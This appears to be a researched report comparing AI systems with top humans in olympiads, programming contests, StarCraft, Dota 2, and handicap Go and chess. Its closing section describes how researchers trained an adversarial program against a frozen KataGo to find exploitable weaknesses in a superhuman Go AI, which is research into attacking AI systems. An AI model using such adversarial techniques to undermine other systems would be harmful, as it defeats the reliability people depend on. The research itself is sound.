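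The scores also leave out the practical examinations. Students at these olympiads work in a laboratory as well as on paper, and the chemistry olympiad's *Protocol on the Final Results* (IChO, 2026) lists separate prizes for the best theoretical and the best practical work. Zhao and colleagues tested only theory, because experiments need apparatus and supervision. A "gold-level" result in physics or chemistry therefore covers only part of what a student must do to win the medal. The IMO has no practical examination, which makes it the cleanest comparison of the four.

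### The ceiling

In 2026, several systems reached the IMO's maximum mark of 42. A system far better than the best contestant gets the same mark as one that is only as good, so a perfect score does not distinguish between them. In chess, a program far better than the world champion wins more games than one that only matches the champion, and its rating keeps rising.

Suppose one system solves 95% of IMO problems and another solves 99.9%, so the first fails fifty times as often. On a six-problem paper, the first would still get full marks 74% of the time (0.95^6) and the second 99%, so their scores would be identical in most years. Scores also cluster near the maximum in the physics olympiad, where six of the fourteen models in ScienceArena scored 29.75 out of 30 on the 2026 theory paper.

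An IMO score cannot show that a system is superhuman, because the best possible result is a tie with the students who also got full marks. In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, so a perfect paper beat the other 659, or 98.9% of the field. The field is strong because each country picks its best students, but it leaves out everyone over 20, and nobody knows how the strongest adult problem-solvers would do under the same conditions.

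Repeating the test solves part of this problem. Opus 5's four perfect papers are evidence of consistency, and a company could run hundreds of attempts. But a student sits the paper only once a year, so there is no comparable figure for the best humans, who may or may not be able to score 42 as consistently.

The other option is to set harder problems, which developers have begun to do. The next test in Anthropic's system card, RiemannBench, consists of 25 research-level problems written by professors, graduate students and olympiad medallists with doctorates. Harder problems leave room for scores to improve, but no group comparable to the olympiad's 666 contestants has taken the test under exam conditions, so there are no equivalent human scores to compare with the AI's.

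## Live programming contests

Programming contests avoid two weaknesses of the mathematical olympiad as a test of AI. A computer marks the answers, so scores don't depend on how generous the graders are, and the problems are hard enough that the best human seldom gets full marks, which leaves room for an AI system to finish clearly ahead. In 2025 AI systems won some of these contests and lost others. In 2026 they outscored every human in both finals of the Japanese platform AtCoder and on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

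### Marking by hidden tests

A contestant reads a problem, writes a program that solves it and sends the code to the organisers' server, which runs it on inputs the contestant has never seen and checks the outputs. The server rejects any program that takes too long or uses too much memory, and much of the difficulty comes from these limits. Suppose the task is to find the two closest points among a million. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion steps, or more than eight minutes at a billion steps a second, while a cleverer method needs well under a second.

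A program that passes the tests may still be wrong, because the tests may miss a rare case. But every contestant faces the same tests, and nobody's judgement affects the score.

In an exact-solution contest, a program either finds the correct answers within the limits or fails. In an optimisation contest, nobody knows the best possible answer. Contestants might have to plan a factory's production, with better plans earning more points. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the ranking shown during an optimisation final is provisional. Afterwards the organisers run each contestant's last program on new inputs, so a program gains nothing by happening to suit the first set.

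The formats differ in other ways that affect the comparison with people. The table's sources are AtCoder's pages for the *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* and the *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm (Open Contest)* and, for the student contests, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026).

| Contest | Human entrants | Time | Problems | What earns points | Limits on submissions |
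|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder exact-solution final, 2026 | 12 individuals | 7 hours | 5 | Complete solutions, worth 900 to 2,500 points each | Five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt |
| AtCoder optimisation final, 2026 | 12 individuals | 2 days, with no submissions overnight | 1 | Quality of the answers | Five-minute wait between submissions |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | Teams of three students sharing a computer | 5 hours | 12 | Complete solutions only | 20-minute penalty for each wrong attempt at a problem the team later solves |
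| IOI, 2026 | Individual school students | Two sessions of 5 hours | 6 | Each part solved, up to 100 points a problem | 50 per problem, at most one a minute |

The time penalties only break ties, so a wrong attempt does little harm, and a system that can write many different programs gains a lot from trying again. If each submission has a one in twenty chance of being right, fifty submissions include at least one correct program 92% of the time. NVIDIA's system at the mathematical olympiad could not make repeated attempts and had to pick a correct proof out of hundreds itself.

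### AtCoder: from a narrow defeat to a sweep

In the 2025 optimisation final, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho and a former OpenAI employee, beat the company's system by about 9.5%, with 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that the contest lasted ten hours and that everyone worked on identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. The submitted programs therefore competed on equal terms, but the model presumably had more computing power for writing them, since a language model needs far more than a contestant's PC provides. The model was comparable to OpenAI's o3. It led for most of the contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), and finished ahead of every human except Dębiak.

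The 9.5% margin is a weak measure of the difference in skill, because points in an optimisation contest have no fixed scale. Squaring everyone's score would have made the margin between the same two programs 20%. Dębiak was also exhausted, having hardly slept during several contests over three days.

In December 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI won an open AtCoder contest with its program ALE-Agent, which had special permission to take part. The 804 participants had four hours to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent first submitted a program after two hours and immediately took the lead. It traded the lead with a human player for a while, then stayed ahead from about two and a half hours in. It called two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 4,800 times in total, and the run cost about $1,300.

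Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight gained from experiments. The agent tried a vast number of variations and found an unexpected form of simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Its logs did not show the kind of insight Nochide had in mind, and he thought people were still better at the part of the problem that needed it.

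ALE-Agent's other results show that it did not reliably beat top human programmers. Its performance across all its AtCoder contests corresponds to a rating of 2592, which would rank it 66th among active players.

The 2026 finals in Tokyo were a harder test. AtCoder invited 12 players to each division based on their 2025 results. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system in both divisions. IBM had also paid for the 1997 chess match its own machine played in, but in Tokyo AtCoder set the problems and ran the tests.

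Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose an optimisation problem designed to help humans, and that OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is a more useful measure of the gap than a percentage of points. Contestants can't probe a program's weaknesses by playing against it in a coding contest, so setting a problem on which AI ought to struggle comes closest to testing its worst-case strength.

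The exact-solution final took place the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. The five problems, A to E, were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so OpenAI's system got full marks. No human solved C or E, so tour1st's points came from A, B and D.

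The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that scales up test-time compute. It solved problems A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had failed several times on D and E. It solved D about three hours in and E later. Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the set. Dębiak considered the late solves a qualitative change, because earlier systems had either solved a problem quickly or made no progress on it.

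The contest had only five problems, but the system's margin was wide enough to be good evidence of a lead over the best individual players. It solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, and the finalists' combined solutions would have scored only 4,300 points. The finalists worked separately, so this doesn't show that the system would beat them as a team. Minaiev also said that in tests on earlier contests the system typically solved every problem in under an hour, which strengthens the evidence.

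AtCoder has since had to reconsider what its ordinary rankings measure. Its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) proposes to keep banning scripts that mass-produce programs with AI and select the best, at least in the longer optimisation contests. An update on 30 July added that the company was considering separate human-only and AI-assisted divisions for these contests. If most entrants start to use AI, rankings without a human-only division will no longer show what people can do unaided.

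### The university championship

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) held its 2025 World Finals in Baku on 4 September, with 139 teams. OpenAI's system received the same problem sheet as the students and sent its programs to the official judge within the same five hours. It solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports.

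OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to write solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. According to company statements collected by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), GPT-5's solutions to 11 problems were correct on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth attempt. The models could compile and test their code but could not use the internet. OpenAI said it had trained neither model for the contest.

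Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved ten problems, eight of them in the first 45 minutes. It competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students, according to Lin and Cheng (2025) in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Its total time was 677 minutes, compared with 1,116 for the University of Tokyo, which also solved ten, in the standings kept by CPHOF, an archive of contest results. Teams are ranked first by problems solved, so Gemini would have come second, behind St. Petersburg State University, which solved more.

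Gemini solved Problem C, which no team managed to do. In this problem, liquid flows through a network of ducts to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the aim is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. Since a duct can be open to any degree, there are infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini's program assigned each reservoir a priority. For any given priorities, a standard method finds the best duct settings. The program then searched for the priorities that made the flow most constrained, because the minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that these lead to the answer to the original problem.

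No team solved C, so the 11 problems that St. Petersburg solved were all the others, including the two that Gemini missed. OpenAI's system therefore solved one more problem than all 139 teams combined. That is a small margin, and the conditions were not equal, because each team's three students had to share one computer while several copies of Gemini, for example, worked on each problem at once. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct but did not check the system or how Google had run it.

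There are no newer results than these. ICPC now lists the next finals for 4 to 9 April 2027, though Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15 to 20 November 2026.

### The informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants get gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, so about half win a medal. In 2024 OpenAI's system reached the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze, even though the company had trained a model specially for the contest and paired it with hand-built software that wrote its own test cases.

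A year later OpenAI instead used general-purpose models, including the one that had reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad, with a light harness to choose among their programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the system entered the contest's online track for AI, with the same five-hour limit and 50 submissions as the students. It finished far above the gold cutoff but behind five of the 330 human contestants.

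At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in Tashkent, the highest human score was 498.27 out of 600. Xu Qiwen of China achieved it in a field of nearly 400, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). An NVIDIA system scored 535.4 on the same problems, which it attempted during the contest, before the organisers published them. The gold medal threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, believe it was the first to outscore the top contestant on any IOI problem set.

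The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Ficek and colleagues say they kept to the students' rules on time, submissions and internet access, but nobody outside the company checked this.

### How NVIDIA's system worked

The system used Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model behind NVIDIA's mathematics entry. Ficek and colleagues trained it further on solutions written by GLM 5.2, which was better at programming. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. They accepted the lower score because the system depended on writing many programs before time ran out.

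For each problem, it worked through five rounds:

1. The model wrote up to 200 programs. In the first round it saw only the problem.
2. Software discarded the programs that did not work and chose ten that differed as much as possible. It began with one promising program, then repeatedly added the program least like those already chosen. It sorted all the programs into ten groups around these and picked the most promising one from each group.
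3. The system submitted the ten programs and received a score for each part of the problem.
4. It recorded the best score so far on each part. The model saw these scores in the next round, along with three earlier programs, which the software chose to keep what already worked, to attack the parts still unsolved and to preserve some variety.
5. In the fifth round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. It also wrote test inputs of its own and a script for scoring the results. The system ran every program on 100 of these inputs and submitted the ten with the highest scores.

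The five rounds used all 50 submissions that the rules allow for each problem. The system could write 1,800 programs for a problem, or 10,800 over the whole contest, and it ran on up to 760 graphics chips. A student would have to submit a new program every two minutes for five hours to use the full allowance on all three of a day's problems, so the limit restricts a machine far more than a person. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

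Much of the system's score came from using the judge's feedback. In tests on the 2025 olympiad, a general version of the system, without the changes made for the 2026 contest, averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. It first passed the gold line of 438.3 in the third round. The judge's scores showed which parts of a problem the system had solved, and the software kept those solutions while the model worked on the rest.

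The gain was much smaller on the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only success or failure. The average rose from 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped rising.

### How much one run can vary

NVIDIA's live score came from a single run, and language models write different programs each time. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the general version five times on the 2026 problems, and it scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. At least one run therefore fell below Xu's 498.27.

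The spread of the general version's five runs gives a rough idea of how often it would beat Xu's score. The highest and lowest of five draws from a bell curve differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 50.8 points suggests a standard deviation of about 22. The runs averaged 23 points above Xu's score, or just over one standard deviation, which implies that about 85% of runs would finish ahead of him. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate. The live version, with its larger last round, may be a little better, but its score of 535.4 is well within the general version's range.

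Xu's score would vary too. He told reporters that his first day had gone badly, so he might have scored more on another occasion. But the top scorer among nearly 400 contestants is usually someone very good who also had a good contest, and would probably score somewhat less on average in repeats. The evidence favours NVIDIA's system over the best student on these six problems, but by a smaller margin than OpenAI had at AtCoder. A different set of problems could change the result by more than the repeat runs suggest, since all the runs used the same six.

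### Old problems and new ones

Most tests of AI programming use problems from past contests, because researchers can then run any model at any time. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 did best, at about the 82nd percentile of human contestants. OpenAI's system reached the 98th percentile at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, but it combined several models and could submit 50 times, so the two figures measure different things.

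In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking updated on 29 October, two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, fully solved all 18 problems from the last three olympiads. These include the six from 2026, on which Xu scored 498.27 and NVIDIA's system 535.4. The models got no feedback from the judge and had to decide when each program was finished. Gemini 4 Argon averaged $5.31 and 24 minutes per problem. At that rate, a full olympiad would cost about $32 and take under two and a half hours, about a quarter of the time students get.

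These results look stronger than NVIDIA's, but the problems were already public, so a model may have seen them and their solutions in training. Zou and colleagues looked for signs of this and found very few, and Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out after the models in its ranking had been trained. Outsiders cannot fully check either claim, because both depend on what the developers put into the training data. Live contests avoid this doubt because their problems are new.

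Live entry also fixes the rules before anyone knows the score. With old problems, developers can adjust a system until it does well, as NVIDIA did with the 2025 olympiad while preparing for 2026. Testers can also change the conditions. The previous version of Vals AI's test let models check their scores as they worked, and the company warns that results from the two versions are not comparable.

Another advantage of a public entry is that outsiders also learn about poor results. AtCoder announced its exhibition matches in advance, and everyone could see OpenAI lose in 2025. NVIDIA could have kept its run secret if its system had scored 300.

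## Matches with restrictions and handicaps

In the programming contests, people and machines worked on the same problems for the same time but with very different resources. Some organisers have deliberately changed the conditions. They may slow the machine down so that its speed doesn't decide the result, or simplify the game so that the machine can play it at all. When the machine is clearly stronger, they can test how large a head start the human needs.

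### StarCraft II: slowing the machine down

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. There are no turns, so a player who gives more commands per minute has an advantage even without planning better. Each player sees the map through a camera that shows only a small part of it at once.

In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games of StarCraft II against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind pointed out that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about a third of a second to react. But it acted much faster in short bursts. The limit was 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, which allowed 50 actions, and the program could use them all in two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. Professionals' action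 counts also include many repeated clicks that change nothing, while the program's actions were exact.

AlphaStar had other advantages. It could see every visible part of the map without moving a camera, which helped it fight on several fronts at once. A different version of it played each of the five games, so what a player learned in one game was of limited use in the next. Wünsch also played a faction other than his usual one.

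When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, it broadcast one more game, in which a new version had to move the camera as a person does. Komincz won. He kept flying a few units into the program's base, and each time it brought its army back. The effect of the camera restriction is unclear from this game, because the new version had trained for only about a week and Komincz had already played five games against its predecessors.

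DeepMind's paper in *Nature* later that year reported tests of AlphaStar under tighter limits, set in consultation with professional players. AlphaStar had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though one action could combine a selection, a command and a target. It played anonymously on the game's public ladder, where it reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three factions and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

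That is an extraordinary result, but it is weaker than the 10–0 score suggested. In a region with 100,000 ranked players, 200 people would still rank above the AI. Like Cicero's anonymous league, the ladder measured only average-case strength.

### Dota 2: simplifying the game

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, and every player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, ran a separate copy of itself for each hero. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

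The restrictions favoured the program. Dota 2 had more than a hundred heroes at the time, but the match allowed only 17 and banned some abilities, such as those that let a player control several units. Choosing heroes that work well together and counter the other side's choices is a large part of professional Dota. The smaller pool made much of OG's knowledge irrelevant and kept the game within what the program had practised. A team no better than OG would also win both games one time in four.

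A few days later, OpenAI let the public play the program under the same restrictions. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), which corresponds to a lead of almost 900 Elo points over the teams it faced. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

Most teams in the public trial were far weaker than OG, yet a few found ways to win within days. Unlike OG, they could play as often as they liked and copy whatever had worked for others. The trial is therefore better evidence of how the program held up when thousands of people were trying to beat it, while OG's two games are better evidence of how it did against the best players.

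### What can differ between the two sides

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), Rodrigo Canaan and colleagues reviewed claims of superhuman skill and separated several kinds of fairness, including whether both sides perceive the game in the same way, can act equally fast and precisely, and have comparable experience, knowledge and computing power. They concluded that a completely fair contest would need a machine that was practically a human being. Organisers therefore have to decide which differences matter for the claim they want to make.

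| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Senses | OpenAI Five received the state of the game as a list of numbers, while its opponents watched a screen |
| Speed | AlphaStar could issue 50 exact commands in a few seconds |
| Knowledge | AlphaGo's developers could study Lee Sedol's whole career, while Lee had seen only an older version of the program |
| Fatigue | Dębiak had hardly slept before he beat OpenAI's system at AtCoder in 2025 |
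| Number of copies | Cicero used a separate machine for each of its six conversations |
| Energy | A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and one powerful graphics card uses several hundred |
| Money | ALE-Agent's four-hour contest cost about $1,300, while a human entrant needs a computer and an afternoon |

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone explains why differences in test conditions matter. He distinguishes performance, which is what someone does in a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A person who forgets a phone number after one hearing may still understand numbers. Firestone suggests limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. He also argues that a machine's odd mistake may come from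 the test conditions and not from a lack of ability.

The 2018 matches showed that AlphaStar performed better than two professionals, but not whether it had the better strategy. The camera and the action limit were meant to test this.

A good reply to all this is that a machine's speed is part of its ability. Nobody makes a calculator wait before it answers, and in Sheet, the multiplication race, the repaired program wins only because it is faster. Speed should count if the claim is that a system beats the best human at the game as people play it, but it interferes with the comparison if the claim is that the system understands the game better. The problem arises when developers credit strategy for a win that came from speed.

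### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three such games in Seoul against KataGo, the free program that most Korean professionals train with. The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on even terms. Shin chose the handicap himself. 이 (2026) reported in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* that he considered it impossible to beat today's programs in an even game, thought three stones would favour him, and settled on two as worth trying.

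Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap against KataGo put him about 17 points ahead before play began, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Other reports put the lead at 18 or 18.5. The writer and game designer Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it only a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. Both descriptions are right, because one move is a small part of a game of 200 or 300 moves, but early moves are worth the most, and a 17-point deficit is hard to overcome against a professional.

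Shin also had more time, five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, and the program had to stop calculating while he thought. The second game lasted 4 hours 50 minutes and almost 300 moves. Even if KataGo used its full 20 seconds on every move, Shin averaged about 100 seconds a move, five times as long. According to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news item, the program ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model released in 2020. Go players disagree about how much the time limit weakened KataGo, since its networks find most of their best moves very quickly.

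| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves |

In the first game KataGo surprised Shin with an early move, and he lost badly. He had hoped to win all three games, but after that loss he thought even one win would be hard.

Shin changed his approach for the second game. He opened with the "flying knife", a long sequence in one corner for which both sides already know the best moves. This filled a good part of the board without giving KataGo a chance to outplay him, and left it less room to make up the 17 points. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said later that at one point he thought he was losing, but he kept his lead through the endgame. The report in 羊城晚报 describes another difficulty that human opponents do not create.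 When a strong program starts a fight or leaves a group of stones undefended, the human assumes it has already worked out the answer, and so tends to avoid the fight.

KataGo changed its opening for the third game, but Shin again played quietly. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that he started with an estimated 99% chance of winning and that there was no fierce fighting in the middle of the game. Go programs learn to estimate winning chances from games they play against themselves, so the 99% is an estimate of how often a program would win from Shin's position. Shin himself lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap.

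### How large is the gap?

Shin's 2–1 victory over KataGo with two stones is consistent with an even contest, in which he would win at least two games out of three half the time, but it is also consistent with many uneven ones. A player with only a 14% chance of winning each game wins at least two out of three about one time in twenty, and a player with a 98% chance fails to win all three about as often. Shin's true chance of winning each game could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

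The match makes it very unlikely that KataGo could normally give Shin four or five stones, because he would then have had little hope with two. The result and Shin's view that three stones would favour him make a gap of roughly two stones plausible under these time limits.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* estimates how far KataGo outplayed Shin by subtracting each result from the starting lead. By this measure, the gap was more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third. The article concludes that the gap shrinks when the human avoids fighting. Shin's account supports this. He said that copying the program's moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he did better when he played in his own style.

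The numbers alone aren't enough to support that conclusion, as the article partly admits. A player who is safely ahead gives up points on purpose to avoid risk, so the final margin is a poor measure of how many points the stronger side could have gained. The first game ended in resignation, so it has no margin. Shin also complained, in effect, about how KataGo plays when it is losing, saying, "Even when it falls behind, it refuses to take low-probability gambits." The program chooses moves that would work against an opponent as strong as itself, which wouldn't fall for such gambits. A program that understood Go equally well but set more traps might have won.

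Shin had also trained with KataGo for years, which Lee Sedol could not have done. According to a 2022 study, he chose the program's preferred move 37.5% of the time, against a professional average of 28.5%. Nothing in the reports suggests that he used the kind of trick amateurs have used to beat Go programs. He won through ordinary, careful Go, so his result is better evidence of the gap in normal play than those amateur wins are.

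Converting a gap in stones into a winning percentage for even games requires knowing how much the margin varies from game to game. If KataGo outplays Shin by 17 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, Shin would win about one even game in 22. With a standard deviation of 7 points, he would win about one in 130. Three games are far too few to estimate the standard deviation. 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin as wanting to play at a greater disadvantage next time, and one of the sponsors plans to hold the event again in 2027. A few years of matches at varying handicaps would measure the gap much better than this match did.

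### Headlines without the handicap

The organisers gave Shin two stones in his match against KataGo because nobody, including Shin, thought he could win without them. Many readers learned about the match from headlines that did not mention this handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is a typical example. Its opening sentence calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, and it goes on to recall Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. A reader who stops there will wrongly think that the best human has caught up with the best program.

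After the second game, the headline of 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called Shin Jin-seo the first human to break through KataGo's wall. Its summary says that he won "even" under a two-stone handicap, which wrongly suggests that he gave the stones rather than received them.

Leaving out the handicap can also hide a machine's achievement. The headline and summary of *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) describe the first game as another human failure to get past AI, ten years after Lee's. They omit that KataGo started about 17 points behind the strongest player in the world, a handicap that makes its win far more impressive than AlphaGo's wins over Lee. Reports should give the handicap and the score together, because each is hard to interpret without the other.

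### Chess: starting a piece down

In chess, a missing pawn is a small handicap, a missing knight is a large one, and a missing rook or queen would normally decide a game between two masters from the start.

In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with handicaps smaller than a knight, such as a missing pawn or several free moves for Nakamura. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight, which implies that he was about 280 Elo points stronger than Komodo with that handicap.

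This was partly because ordinary engines, like Deep Blue, assume that the opponent will find the best reply. An engine that starts a knight down evaluates all its moves as losing against perfect play, and it may allow an exchange of pieces because its evaluation gets no worse. But every exchange makes the human's extra knight count for more and leaves the human with fewer chances to make a mistake.

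The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, have since trained versions to play from such positions. These versions keep the game complicated and set traps that a perfect player would avoid but a person short of time often falls into. Players who have faced them online say that they now comfortably beat grandmasters when they start without a knight, and can give masters a serious game when they start without a rook or even the queen.

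By these accounts, a fair handicap for a typical grandmaster in fast chess is now more than a knight. It is probably smaller in slow games, where people have time to spot traps. Formal matches at slow speeds would give a more reliable estimate than online games do.

The change from Smerdon's win to Leela's results came largely from training a program to play against fallible opponents, so it doesn't show an equal gain in ordinary playing strength. KataGo has had little training of that kind. If its developers trained it this way, the handicap Shin needs could grow without KataGo getting any better at even games.

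## Programs trained to beat a superhuman Go program

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo in 2026. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a program built on KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap. Pelrine had learned his method by studying another program, one that loses to beginners. Wang and colleagues had trained that program only to beat KataGo.

### The rules that matter

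In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

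A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either would have no liberties. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes and the opponent can capture it whenever necessary. Players usually leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game. Sometimes two groups without eyes surround each other. The one with more liberties generally wins the race to capture, so players learn early to count liberties.

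A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in these experiments). Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them, but programs need a mechanical rule. Under the rules used most often in KataGo's training, only provably dead stones are removed, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

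### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search, as AlphaGo did. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the design. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where to look next, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

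V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average evaluation of the positions the search has already examined after that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. The search has tried that move n times and has tried moves from that position N times in total.

Suppose the search has made 100 tries. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average evaluation of 0.60 and a network probability of 0.5, so A scores 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.07, or 0.67. It has tried move B nine times, with an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.2, so B scores 0.55 plus a bonus of 0.22, or 0.77, and the search tries B next. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search has never tried it. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it has tried most. The number of positions it examines before each move is called the number of visits.

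KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win, and the search improved as the network did. The network also learned to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, which helped it learn where a lost game had gone wrong. After 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics chips, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal search. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 chips for about two weeks. Volunteers later contributed far more computing power to KataGo, and by late 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

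### How many visits make KataGo superhuman

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength indirectly. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30 while examining 80,000 positions a move. They assumed ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, a lead of about 400 Elo points, and used games between programs to estimate KataGo's strength relative to ELF.

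| KataGo's visits per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | World's top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the top player, at 3,845 |

By this estimate, KataGo is superhuman at anything above about 128 visits. The estimate is uncertain because it starts from a 20–0 record, which is also consistent with a true winning rate of only 83%, or a lead of about 280 points. It also assumes that rating differences can be added up from one program to the next, as they can if strength is a single scale, but the attack later cast doubt on that assumption. Most of the experiments below used 4,096 visits or more, so the estimate could be several hundred points too high and KataGo would still be superhuman in ordinary play. Shin's need for two handicap stones also supports that conclusion.

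### Training the attacker

The attackers allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but not to look inside it or change it. Anyone can do this with a program they have downloaded. Their training method was a modified version of KataGo's own:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it learned nothing from the games, and had the attacker play against it instead of against a copy of itself.
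2. The attacker's network started from random values, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses and not simply become a stronger version of KataGo. It was also much smaller, needing about a fiftieth of the calculation per position.
3. The attacker learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When searching, the attacker used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
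5. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, because a random player would lose every game against the newest one. Once it won often enough, the researchers replaced the opponent with a stronger version, and after the newest version they kept increasing the number of visits, up to 131,072.

The predictions in the fourth step were imperfect because they gave the move that KataGo's network would choose without search, whereas KataGo was usually searching. Fully simulating KataGo at every step would have multiplied the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits.

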